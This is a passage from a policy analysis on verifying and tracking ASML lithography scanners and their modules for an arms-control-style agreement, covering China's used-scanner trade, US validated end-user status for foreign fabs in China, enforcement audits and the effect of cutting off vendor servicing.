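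Bloomberg described ASML as trying to prove a negative. For whole machines, ASML could do this without searching China, by showing that all 340 EUV machines are somewhere else. Only a few chipmakers and research centres own them, and none of the declared machines is in China, so inspectors could check them all without Beijing's permission. US officials could begin with Intel's machines in the United States. Each owner would list its serial numbers without first seeing ASML's list, and inspectors would compare the two lists and visit the machines.

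This would miss a 341st machine that ASML had built and left off its list. To look for one, inspectors could ask Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the laser that hits the tin, how many sets they had delivered. They would have to subtract spares and replacements, and some doubt would remain. The check also would not settle the allegation about parts and transport equipment. For that, inspectors would need to see what ASML and its suppliers had sent to China.

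The officials' secrecy also made it difficult for ASML to defend itself. The company could have answered a claim about a particular serial number, date or fab with service records and a visit, but it couldn't investigate a machine that nobody would identify. Its shares fell by as much as 2.7% on the day of Bloomberg's report. The officials may have had good reason to protect their sources, but under an agreement they could pass the details to a verification body in confidence, as intelligence agencies already do with nuclear inspectors. The body could then ask to see ten EUV machines, including the suspect one, at several sites, so that neither ASML nor the fab would know which machine had prompted the request.

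## China's market for used scanners and parts

The American allegations against ASML also concerned components, so a count of complete machines could not settle them. Companies in China buy and sell older scanners and their parts, some of them at public auctions, and much of this trade is legal. A register is most likely to contain errors in this market, because each resale can add an owner the maker doesn't know and each dismantled machine becomes a supply of parts.

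### How a scanner is resold

*Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021) follows one machine through three owners. In about 1996, ASML sold a PAS 5500/200, an older type that uses 365 nm light, to the American memory maker Micron. Micron later sold off its equipment for 200 mm wafers because the industry was moving to 300 mm, and an investment bank that leased and resold chipmaking equipment found a buyer for this machine. ASML eventually refurbished it, upgraded it to a different model and sold it to a company making chips for virtual reality. The same salesman, Ted Shafer, worked on all three sales, twice for ASML and once for the bank. A register would have to record the sales history that he could remember.

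A fab can sell a used scanner directly, hire a bank or broker to sell it, or offer it to ASML, which has bought back old machines since 1997. ASML refurbishes some of them and gives them a full warranty. According to ASML's *Circular economy*, the company also buys machines that no longer run and takes parts from decommissioned ones.

Brokers' records vary widely in detail. An advertisement on the marketplace Moov for a PAS 5500/250 lists the machine's year, wafer size and operating status as "Unknown", and offers transport, insurance and refurbishment. CAE Online's *Used ASML PAS 5500 / 550D #9191419 for sale* gives the year of manufacture, laser model and lens inspection results, which is enough for inspectors to start tracing the machine.

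ASML sold 28 used systems in 2023, working back from figures in Data Center Dynamics. It sold 38 in 2024 and 27 in 2025, according to ASML (2026), followed by 12 in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second, according to ASML's half-year results. That makes 17 of the 170 lithography systems it sold in the first half of 2026. (The 2025 figures also give a better total for scanners than the 535 units in the annual report, since ASML sold 300 new lithography systems that year and 27 used ones.)

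These numbers leave out every machine that a fab, bank or broker sells without ASML. About 5,000 ASML machines are in use. If each is resold once in 30 years, about 170 are sold every year, and if each is resold twice, about 330. ASML's 27 sales in 2025 would then be roughly 8% to 16% of the total. The resale rate is a guess, but it would have to be very low for ASML to handle most of the trade.

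ASML says it measures a machine's life "in decades, not years". According to Hofman, a leading chipmaker typically keeps a new machine for 10 to 15 years, moving it to less demanding chip layers as newer machines arrive. If Chinese-owned fabs do the same, the 179 immersion scanners that CTS counts as delivered to them in 2024 and 2025 would come up for resale between 2034 and 2040.

Some immersion scanners are already on the market. *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026) reports that CTS points to used NXT:1980Di machines. ASML's refurbished range includes early NXT models, but most of the machines it has refurbished so far matter little for AI. According to Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, ASML usually refurbishes around 30 machines a year, all DUV, and 20 to 25 of them are from the PAS families.

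### Korean machines in warehouses

In 2024 the Financial Times reported that the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling used chipmaking equipment because they feared breaking US export controls on China and Western sanctions on Russia, according to a Reuters summary by Kaur. Mobile World Live says the report relied on three equipment traders, who said the companies had been storing old machines in warehouses since 2022. One source said that some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia.

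The two companies have not confirmed this. Samsung said it followed US export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*. That article also describes a narrower policy, under which the companies stopped selling to Chinese buyers only. None of these reports gives the number of scanners among the stored machines, though there were probably some.

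A register of whole machines would have worked well here. Each scanner's entry would have changed from "running" to "stored", with the warehouse's address. If Samsung had then sold one to a dealer in China, both parties would have had to report the sale. If the dealer had resold it to Russia and Russia was outside the agreement, the register would not have shown where the scanner went after it crossed the border, but inspectors would have known to ask the dealer.

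The sale of a single lens or stage from a stored machine could go unnoticed for years, because nobody tries to switch on a scanner in a warehouse. Export controls that discourage owners from selling old machines therefore add to the stock of parts that need seals.

### Second-hand parts in Chinese DUV scanners

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs were improving the ASML scanners they already had. According to sources cited in ZDNet Korea's *中, ASML 장비 개조해 AI칩 생산 확대…수출통제 우회*, the fabs bought wafer stages, as well as lenses and sensors for more precise alignment, on the second-hand market abroad. They had the parts shipped to China, where engineers from other companies fitted them. Tom's Hardware says several advanced fabs, including SMIC's, had been improving NXT immersion scanners in this way for about a year.

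The sources were anonymous. ASML replied that it obeys the law and doesn't support upgrades that raise performance beyond what the law allows. This reply is only about ASML's own conduct, so it doesn't rule out that others did the work.

The fabs wanted better overlay and higher speed, and both would matter to an agreement. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives 28 nm as the finest wiring pitch in TSMC's 5 nm process, which makes each gap 14 nm wide. Misalignment could take up 18% of that gap on an NXT:1980i, which has an overlay of 2.5 nm, and 11% on an NXT:2100i, which has an overlay of 1.5 nm. No report claims that the refitted machines match the NXT:2100i, but with even part of that improvement, a fab would throw away fewer chips.

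A gain in speed is easier to express as a number of extra machines. If refits raised the output of the 270 NXT:1980i scanners in the CTS count by 10%, Chinese fabs would gain the equivalent of 27 more scanners, but the register would still list 270 at the same locations.

A register of whole machines would therefore have recorded none of this, unless a foreign dealer had bought a complete scanner to strip it, and even then it would have shown the purchase but not where the parts went. A list of modules would work better, because the wafer stage would disappear from one machine's entry and inspectors could later find it in another machine. But alignment sensors are not among the five modules proposed earlier for the register, and they are small enough to send by post. To detect those, inspectors would have to compare a scanner's measured overlay with the results of its last acceptance test.

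Software restrictions can also limit upgrades. Fedasiuk and Torres write in their American Enterprise Institute paper that a December 2024 US rule restricts licences for software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning, but that Chinese engineers have reportedly carried on with their own tools.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Jacobs summarises the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team finished the machine in early 2025. It takes up almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

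Former ASML engineers, some of them using false names, built the prototype, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). They used parts from older ASML machines, and the wider project also uses second-hand Nikon and Canon equipment, often bought at auctions in China through sites such as Alibaba Auction. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* makes the stronger claim that the availability of second-hand ASML parts "has allowed China to build a domestic prototype".

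All these accounts come from one Reuters investigation with anonymous sources, so they don't corroborate one another. Chinese ministries and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the project, did not respond to requests for comment. In July 2026 Reuters still described the machine as years from production, and Tom's Hardware wrote in an August headline that it had produced no chips.

The reports don't list the parts, but a DUV lens would be useless in an EUV machine because glass absorbs EUV light. Stages, position sensors, vibration dampers and electronics are more likely, although some would need changes to work in a vacuum. Most of these could come from an ordinary DUV scanner, so the prototype is weak evidence that anyone took apart an EUV machine. It is also consistent with ASML's statement that it never shipped China a component specially designed for an EUV machine.

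Inspectors would have had great difficulty tracing the prototype. Suppose a Chinese fab closes and a court auctions its old KrF scanner. An engineering company buys the machine, removes the stage and some sensors, and sells the stage separately and the frame for scrap. If the register covered every DUV type, it would record the auction, because the scanner was still whole, but miss the sale of the stage. If it covered only EUV and immersion machines, it would miss both. Neither version would have listed the prototype itself, which has no commercial maker, delivery record or first customer.

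### Tracing owners and modules

A scanner can change owners months before or after it moves. For example, a fab may send one to a dealer's warehouse while still owning it. The register's separate notices for moves and changes of owner should therefore quote the same serial numbers. When a fab goes bankrupt, the duty to report has to pass to whoever controls its assets, because the staff who filed the notices may have left.

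Refurbishment makes even the serial number uncertain. According to Hofman, ASML can turn an old PAS 5500 into a newer model or convert it to a different wavelength, and since 2009 it has built every "new" PAS 5500 around the core of a used one. If the rebuilt machine gets a new number, the register will show one scanner missing and another with no history. The simplest rule is to keep the frame's original number permanently and record every later model name under it. The same rule should apply to modules, because ASML also uses parts from old machines to build extra modules.

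Tracking modules would also limit how many scanners anyone could secretly assemble from parts. A working machine needs one of each main module, so

H ≤ min(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅)

H is the number of hidden machines, and each u is the number of unaccounted-for modules of one kind. Suppose dealers around the world have lost track of six light sources, five sets of illumination optics, two projection lenses, four mask stages and seven wafer stages. At most two complete scanners could be built from these 24 modules, because there are only two projection lenses.

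A verification body with little money should therefore watch projection lenses first. If it could account for every lens, no one could build a complete scanner from the other missing modules. That would no longer hold if a Chinese company learned to make good enough lenses. Tracking lenses also wouldn't prevent upgrades, since someone could still install all seven missing wafer stages in existing machines.

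Fedasiuk and Torres would also start with complete machines and deal with components later, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one. This is a good argument for new scanners, but it is weaker for the 2025 refits, where the fabs already had complete machines and needed only a few better parts.

Brokers would need duties of their own, because they often arrange a sale without ever owning the machine. A workable set would be short:

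- Hold a licence, and lose it for dealing in unregistered modules.
- Send the serial numbers of covered machines and modules to the verification body before advertising them.
- Keep the names of buyers and sellers for as long as the module exists.
- Open warehouses to inspectors.
- Report buyers who want parts for a machine they won't identify.

Auction sites could automatically check serial numbers against the register and block listings that didn't match. Chinese sites would do this only if the Chinese government enforced the rule. Even then, a state-backed project could buy privately, but it would lose access to an open market where nobody asks what the parts are for.

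### Proof of scrapping

"Scrapped" can mean that a scanner was crushed or that a dealer is selling it piece by piece. ASML itself routinely takes parts from machines that customers have retired and uses them to keep other scanners running. The operators of a register should therefore close a machine's entry only after they have recorded what happened to each main module.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still have happened |
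| --- | --- | --- |
| A scrap dealer's invoice | The owner sold the machine as scrap | The dealer resold it, whole or in parts |
| Photographs of a cut-up frame | Someone destroyed a frame | The modules were removed first, or the frame came from another machine |
| The maker's receipt for returned modules | Those modules are back with the maker | The owner sold the other modules |
| An inspector's record of destroying the optics and stages, with their marks checked | Those modules will never print again | The owner sold sensors and other small parts |

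Suppose a dealer buys four immersion scanners to break up for parts. They contain 20 main modules. Fabs report fitting six, an inspector watches the dealer destroy nine, and three are still in the warehouse, which leaves two missing. If those two are a wafer stage and a light source, inspectors know what to look for. A register of whole machines would list all four scanners as scrapped and show no discrepancy.

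Owners would object to destroying valuable parts, but they would have to destroy a module only if they wanted to stop accounting for it. They could sell a lens to any declared fab, as long as the lens stayed on the register.

### A comparison with aircraft parts

Aviation has tracked durable parts this way for decades, though it doesn't track individual bolts and seals as closely. Some durable parts, such as the discs in a jet engine, must come out of service after a set number of flights. In the United States, the seller of an aircraft has to pass on records showing how much of its life each of these parts has used. Anyone who removes one must make sure it can't go back into service beyond its limit, for instance by tagging it, storing it separately or cutting it up. A workshop that repairs a part issues a release certificate with the part's serial number.

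The weak point has been the brokers, whom US regulators do not license. In 2023 it emerged that AOG Technics, a small London dealer, had sold jet engine parts with forged certificates. Mechanics at the Portuguese airline TAP had noticed that a supposedly new part looked worn, and the engine's manufacturer confirmed the paperwork was false. Airlines in several countries then had to find and remove the dealer's parts. A scanner register could prevent this kind of fraud by letting buyers check a serial number with the verification body instead of trusting the seller's certificate.

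But TAP's mechanics looked closely because a bad part could have brought down an aircraft. An airline wants complete records, and parts without them lose most of their value. A fab that is secretly adding capacity would prefer a lens without records, and might pay extra for it. Rules that protect honest buyers would therefore catch careless dealers and thieves, but not a buyer and seller who both want to hide the sale. To catch that pair, the body needs a report from someone else, such as the engineer who removed the module, the shipping company or the maker. It would also help if ASML serviced only scanners with complete records, because an untraceable machine would then be worth less even to a dishonest owner.

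### The thousands of machines that make ordinary chips

Most old scanners print sensors, car chips and medical electronics, often for small companies, and have nothing to do with AI. About 4,000 of ASML's machines belong to its PAS 5500, AT and XT families. Applying the same rules to all of them as to an NXT:1980i would make the important reports hard to find among thousands of harmless ones.

The PAS 5500 can safely stay off the register because it is too imprecise for AI chips and takes smaller wafers than advanced fabs use. The XT family is harder to exclude because it includes some early immersion models, which should count as immersion scanners whatever their name, and dry ArF models that can print finer patterns than their age suggests.

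SemiAnalysis made that case in early 2023. To produce wiring with a 40 nm pitch by quadrupling, a fab has to print lines with a half-pitch of 80 nm. For a dry ArF scanner, the resolution formula gives k1 = 80 × 0.93 ÷ 193, or 0.385, which is above the physical limit of 0.25. A dry scanner therefore has enough resolution to print the wiring of a 7 nm chip. By the same method, the best KrF scanners have enough resolution for a 14 nm process. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the cost of lithography would make a 14 nm wafer only about 19% more expensive.

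Overlay is the main obstacle, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. Quadrupling can produce all the fine lines from one exposure, but the fab then needs other masks to cut the lines and connect them to the next layer, and a dry scanner would put too many of the cuts in the wrong place. A state with more than 300 immersion scanners has little reason to try quadrupling with dry scanners, though a state with none might.

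Fedasiuk and Torres suggest defining controlled scanners by measurable features, including aperture, overlay, wavelength and the use of immersion. A register could define them the same way. EUV and immersion machines would have full entries that list their modules. Owners of dry ArF scanners would send in a list once a year and give notice only before exporting a machine or breaking it up. If inspectors found that refits had brought some dry scanners close to the overlay of immersion machines, those scanners would also need full entries.

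This would still leave out some of the parts that could go into a prototype like Shenzhen's. The gap could widen because ASML wants reused parts to fit several of its platforms, according to *Sustainability*, an article from the Dutch Society for Precision Engineering. Tracking every stage and sensor from thousands of old scanners would be a poor way to find one laboratory. A better rule would require states to declare any machine that produces EUV light for lithography, regardless of who built it or where its parts came from, and to let inspectors visit it long before it printed a chip.

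## Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China under US validated end-user status

There is precedent for foreign inspectors visiting factories in China. Since 2007 the United States has let selected factories there, called validated end-users (VEUs), receive controlled American goods without a licence for each shipment, provided they agree to visits by US officials. Fabs owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had this status until the end of 2025. The CTS count of 343 immersion scanners does not include foreign-owned fabs like these, so an agreement would need another way to find out which machines they have.

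### How a factory qualifies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the programme. Under BIS's regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a factory can apply for itself or a supplier can apply for it. The applicant names each site and each type of item it would receive. According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, someone with authority to bind the company must also sign a statement agreeing to use the goods only for permitted civil purposes, keep records and allow on-site reviews.

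A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments reviews the company's record with American goods, its links to other companies and its ability to prevent misuse. It also considers whether officials should visit before it votes. Approval must be unanimous, but a majority can withdraw it, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the committee's rules. If only the four departments vote, withdrawing a fab's approval takes three votes.

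An approved factory can use the goods only at the approved site and can't move them to another of its own sites unless BIS has authorised that too. This restriction is stricter than the 14 days' notice proposed earlier for moving a scanner, but the VEU record-keeping rules are much looser than those of a register would be.

| | VEU regulation, for a chip fab | Register of scanners |
| --- | --- | --- |
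| What the records identify | Export-control category, quantity, value and site | Serial number of each machine and its main modules |
| Regular reports | Once a year, from companies that re-export goods to the fab from a third country | Notice of each delivery, move and module change, from both parties |
| Inspection | When US officials ask | Every three months |
| When the duties end | When the goods no longer need a licence, although old records stay open to review | When an inspector has certified the machine's destruction |

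BIS requires more reporting from data centres, which have been able to obtain a version of the status since 2024. Their operators must report twice a year what equipment they hold, when it arrived, who received it and what their customers use it for. The same duty would have suited fabs, though BIS says it often requires regular reports from individual VEUs, so it may have more information on the Korean fabs than the regulation suggests.

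### Approval, revocation and annual licences

The first five companies joined the validated end-user programme in October 2007, and three of them could receive chipmaking equipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the auditing arm of the US Congress, names the three as the Chinese business of the American toolmaker Applied Materials and two Chinese chipmakers, Hua Hong NEC and SMIC. In 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for American goods. Even careful screeners in 2007 could not have known how Washington would regard SMIC in 2020, when the company probably still had many of its older machines.

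SK Hynix's Chinese fab joined the validated end-user (VEU) program in October 2010 and Samsung's in July 2013, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on chipmaking equipment for China but temporarily exempted the two Korean companies. A year later it made the exemption permanent by widening their VEU status. Samsung could receive everything covered by US export rules that it needed to make NAND, the flash memory used for storage, and SK Hynix everything it needed to make DRAM, a computer's working memory. The only exception was EUV equipment and the parts, software and technology designed for it.

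On 29 August 2025, less than two years after the permanent exemption began, BIS announced that it would end the validated end-user status of Samsung, SK Hynix and a fab in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel, effective 31 December. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS called the programme a loophole. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) contains no claim that any of the fabs had broken the rules. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the decision selfish.

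TSMC's Nanjing fab isn't in the notice, but TSMC said the US government had told it the fab would lose its VEU status on the same date. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also describes the affected fabs as belonging to South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

BIS expected the removals to lead to 1,000 extra licence applications a year. It estimated the burden at 495 hours, or about half an hour per form, not counting the time a fab spends waiting for an answer. It later granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, which presumably require far fewer forms. IBS Electronics (2026), an electronics distributor relaying a Reuters report, says the licences are meant to maintain production but not to expand it or allow major upgrades. TSMC announced a similar licence for its Nanjing fab at the start of 2026.

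Annual licences granted for 2026 don't cover shipments in 2027, so each company needs a new approval unless it regains VEU status. The VEU section was still in the regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, but readmission would again require a unanimous vote. A fab that orders equipment a year or more ahead therefore can't know whether it will be allowed to receive it.

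### China's permission for visits

In October 2007, the month Washington approved the first VEUs, China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese companies needed its permission to host foreign officials for export-control investigations, so a company's written consent to inspections was not enough. The ministry also asked the United States not to approve any more VEUs until the two governments had agreed on how visits would work.

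The United States and China already had an agreement on ordinary end-use checks, in which US officials confirm that goods are being used where and how the buyer declared. China had restricted the number and scope of these checks until the End-Use Visit Understanding of 2004, which is classified, set procedures and allowed more of them. But the understanding relied on End-User Statements, which China's Ministry of Commerce issues for shipments, and the VEU rules didn't require these statements. BIS asked the first five VEUs to obtain them anyway, and one VEU told GAO that some suppliers had kept using ordinary licences to avoid the extra work.

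GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the two governments had agreed on visits. BIS refused, arguing that it could use the 2004 understanding in the meantime. In January 2009, when the programme was 19 months old, the governments reached a separate agreement, also classified, and US officials told GAO that they had begun their reviews. If a treaty left inspection procedures for later talks, scanners could go unchecked for just as long.

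In October 2022 the United States adopted a policy that gave China a stronger reason to allow checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder for the company to buy. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The policy pressures the government by punishing a company that may have been willing to let US officials in.

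### How many checks take place

The best figures are in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers checks on goods already shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong. US fiscal years begin in October. The last column is calculated.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks approved | Exports per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
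| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The number nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began the month BIS announced its policy on blocked checks. The policy may well have caused the increase, but China also lifted most of its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, and the figures don't distinguish between the two effects.

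The last column makes the coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods that don't need checking. The number of visits is more useful for planning an agreement. BIS approved an average of 128 checks a year across all products. The quarterly scanner counts proposed earlier would take 100 visits a year for 25 Chinese fabs, more than three-quarters of that average.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 approved checks were still open in BIS's case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and staff had failed to close the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list. The system sends no reminders, and BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate but accepted the recommendations.

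The 23 missed checks involved goods worth $1.75 million in total, far too little to include a new immersion scanner. Still, a body that inspected scanners could make the same clerical mistake, and each missed visit would help a fab hide that it had removed a machine. The register should automatically flag machines that are overdue for inspection, and member governments should see the list of flagged machines.

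### The Applied Materials shipments

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending ion implanter equipment to SMIC without licences. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the shipments in enough detail to judge whether documents or a visit would have exposed them.

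Until September 2020 Applied Materials built the main modules of these implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. On 25 September BIS told it that such shipments now needed a licence, and in December SMIC went on the Entity List. The company applied for licences but feared losing the business to foreign competitors while it waited, so it sped up a plan that it used only for SMIC. Workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and sent them, with nearly all the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there finished and tested most of the modules, and the company sent them on to China. One type of module needed no work in Korea and was only stored there.

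Equipment for 54 implanters reached SMIC by this route between March 2021 and June 2022. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments, which brought the total value to $126 million.

The company's trade staff believed that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product that needed no American licence. That test comes from customs law and is not part of the export rules. BIS treated this as a misunderstanding of the law and did not accuse the company of disguising the buyer. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce.

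Any outside auditor who knew the rules could have found the shipments in the company's internal records. SMIC ordered each machine, and the company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. Employees overrode the block when a machine met their checklist for "substantial transformation", so a list of the overrides would have identified the machines. The export papers for the shipments from Massachusetts to Korea would probably have been less revealing, since it is unremarkable for a company to send parts to its own subsidiary in an allied country.

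Inspectors visiting SMIC would have found the implanters but might not have realised that anything was wrong. SMIC had bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, most of which had needed no licence, and many were still running. To pick out the illegally exported ones, inspectors would have needed a list of serial numbers with delivery dates and licences. They might not have visited SMIC, because BIS uses shipping records, licences and intelligence to choose its checks, and this equipment had no licence and had left the United States for Korea. The settlement came almost five years after the first shipment.

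A register that covered implanters would have revealed the deliveries sooner. Applied Materials thought they were legal, so it would have had no reason to hide them, and BIS could have asked about the missing licence as soon as the first delivery appeared in the register. The case is much weaker evidence that a register would catch smugglers, who, like dishonest dealers in used parts, would not report their deliveries.

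### Scanners under Dutch and Japanese licences

According to the Applied Materials order, American export law usually covers a machine made abroad only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it, although there are exceptions. A scanner shipped from the Netherlands to a Korean fab in China might therefore never have appeared in VEU records, and American officials might have had no grounds for asking to see it.

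The Netherlands and Japan each license their own exports of immersion scanners. For an individual licence, European Union rules normally require the buyer to sign a statement of how it will use the goods. Dutch customs can investigate an exporter in the Netherlands but has no powers inside a Chinese fab. The Dutch government would need China's agreement to visit one, as the United States does.

Japanese makers of machine tools, including DMG Mori, fit some of their machines with a sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it. The owner then has to ask the maker to unlock it, so the maker learns of the move. A similar sensor on a scanner could alert the verification body without locking the machine, since a false alarm that stopped production would cost the fab far too much.

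### Adapting the programme for a treaty

The VEU programme shows that chipmakers will accept foreign inspectors in China if they get something valuable in return. Samsung and SK Hynix had expensive fabs there and needed a steady supply of American equipment and parts. They are also based in South Korea, an American ally. A Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List has little to gain from admitting inspectors if it still cannot buy what it needs. An agreement could give it a reason to admit them by guaranteeing parts and repairs for scanners that pass inspection, but the MATCH Act is meant to do the opposite by cutting off servicing for tools already in China.

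Any such guarantee would have to be harder to withdraw than VEU status. As far as is publicly known, the Korean fabs lost theirs because US policy changed, not because they had broken its conditions. A company can ask the committee to reconsider, but the same departments decide again. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that a fab might admit inspectors for years and still lose its supplies. Under a treaty, a joint body could suspend the guarantee only after inspectors had found a breach, and the fab could appeal the finding to people who hadn't made it.

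The right to inspect should also be separate from the supply of goods. A VEU consents to on-site reviews as a condition of its status, so when the United States revoked that status, it lost that basis for visiting fabs that still had the machines. It can write inspection conditions into the replacement licences, but those also need renewing. A treaty could make the right last as long as the scanner exists, regardless of who owns it or the state of trade. China would consent once, when it joined, as states do when they accept IAEA inspections. A later refusal would then breach the treaty, rather than being a disagreement about a particular visit, as it is now.

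The Korean and Taiwanese fabs would be good places to test such inspections. Their owners already know what American officials ask for, and they would welcome a more reliable supply than annual licences offer. A trial there would also produce the first count of the immersion scanners that CTS left out. But success at Samsung's fab would be poor evidence that inspections would work at SMIC's. The Korean and Taiwanese companies have shareholders, customers and governments outside China who would object if they hid a machine, while SMIC is partly state-owned and has fewer such constraints.

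## Loss of vendor service, from Fujian Jinhua to the MATCH Act

A promise of parts and repairs will persuade a Chinese chipmaker to admit inspectors only if its scanners would deteriorate without that service. Some American lawmakers instead want to exploit this dependence through the MATCH Act, which would end foreign servicing of many scanners already in China. Its supporters expect the machines to deteriorate. The speed of that decline also matters to an agreement, because a fleet that halves in a year will soon need far fewer inspections than one that lasts for decades.

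### What wears out

Few service intervals for scanners have been published. In an American Enterprise Institute paper, Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often provides it on site in China. They want that service to end. Their figure is for the whole machine, but its parts wear at very different rates.

The laser is likely to need new parts first. An argon fluoride laser makes light by sending an electrical discharge through gas containing fluorine. The discharge erodes the electrodes and the fluorine corrodes the metal around them, so engineers must refresh the gas often and eventually replace the whole chamber. Laser makers rate their chambers in tens of billions of pulses. On the earlier assumptions of 27,000 pulses per wafer pass and 1.69 million passes a year, an immersion scanner fires about 46 billion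 pulses a year. A chamber rated at 30 billion pulses would last about eight months, and one rated at 60 billion would last about 16 months.

Most other parts deteriorate more slowly or less predictably.

| Part | How it deteriorates | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illumination optics | Intense 193 nm light damages the glass, and vapours leave deposits on it | Less light reaches the wafer, so each exposure takes longer |
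| Projection lens | The same, but over many years | Lines blur or shift |
| Immersion hood, which holds the water under the lens | Seals wear and surfaces get dirty | Bubbles and stray droplets cause defects |
| Wafer table | The tiny pins that support the wafer wear down | Parts of the wafer are out of focus |
| Stage, cables and position sensors | The stage steps between fields about 25,000 times an hour | Overlay worsens, or the stage fails |
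| Calibration | Wear, temperature and new parts shift the settings | Focus and overlay drift |
| Software | It doesn't wear out, but an old version may not support a new part | Often none until someone changes a part |

A fab's own engineers can clean many of these parts and correct small drifts with test wafers. Replacing a main module is harder, because they must then realign the machine, usually with the maker's software and special tools.

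EUV scanners need even more maintenance. Their droplet generators push molten tin through a very fine nozzle, which can clog. Tin also slowly coats the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the exploding droplets. Suppose the source fires 60,000 times a second for half of the scanner's 6,132 working hours a year, which is about 660 billion pulses. If the collector loses 0.05% of its reflectivity with every billion pulses, it would lose 28% in a year. A thief who restarted a stolen EUV machine would therefore soon need a new collector. The MATCH Act's service rules matter mainly for immersion scanners, though, since China has no declared EUV machines.

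### Stopped machines and worse chips

A failed laser chamber stops a scanner at once, whereas a worn stage may only make it less precise. If overlay error grows from 2.5 nm to 4 nm, it takes up a fifth of a 20 nm gap instead of an eighth. The fab can keep printing if it throws away more chips.

Multi-patterning makes AI chips unusually sensitive to this kind of wear. If each of the 34 exposures for a 7 nm wafer spoiled an extra 1% of the remaining good dies, 71% (0.99^34) of otherwise good dies would survive, and a 40% yield would fall to 28%. People outside the fab probably wouldn't notice, because the scanner would still be in place and its laser would fire as many pulses as before.

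The fab could avoid that loss on its most valuable chips. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, only about a dozen layers of a 7 nm chip are fine enough to need two or more exposures on an immersion scanner. The fab could reserve its best scanners for these layers and move worn ones to coarser layers or older products. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to the Hindustan Times. If the Chinese government gave AI priority, a loss of service could reduce the supply of these chips before that of AI accelerators.

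### Fabs that have lost support

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory start-up, lost its American suppliers before it had a working production line. The US Commerce Department announced on 29 October 2018 that it was putting the company on the Entity List. Engineers from American toolmakers left within days, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended their joint development work. Jinhua had hoped to start volume production around the beginning of 2019, but it stalled for years. In February 2024 an American judge acquitted it of stealing trade secrets from Micron, and by the end of that year the trade press was describing it as selling cheap, older-generation memory.

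The American companies mainly supplied tools for depositing, etching and inspecting layers, and they were still setting up the fab when they left. Jinhua is therefore good evidence that a new fab can't easily start without its suppliers, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long a scanner lasts in a working fab.

YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, was already in production when the United States restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from YMTC and paused support for equipment already installed there. In December the United States added YMTC to the Entity List, and the research firm TrendForce predicted that the company might have to leave the market for its main product by 2024. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff. But its 232-layer chips continued to appear in products in 2023, and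 a denser generation had appeared by early 2025. YMTC doesn't publish enough output data to show how much production it lost.

YMTC lost support from KLA, which makes inspection equipment, and Lam, which makes etching and deposition tools, but it had support for its scanners throughout. In October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop supporting customers in China, but staff of other nationalities could continue. YMTC's recovery therefore shows that a fab can get by without KLA and Lam, but not whether it can get by without scanner support.

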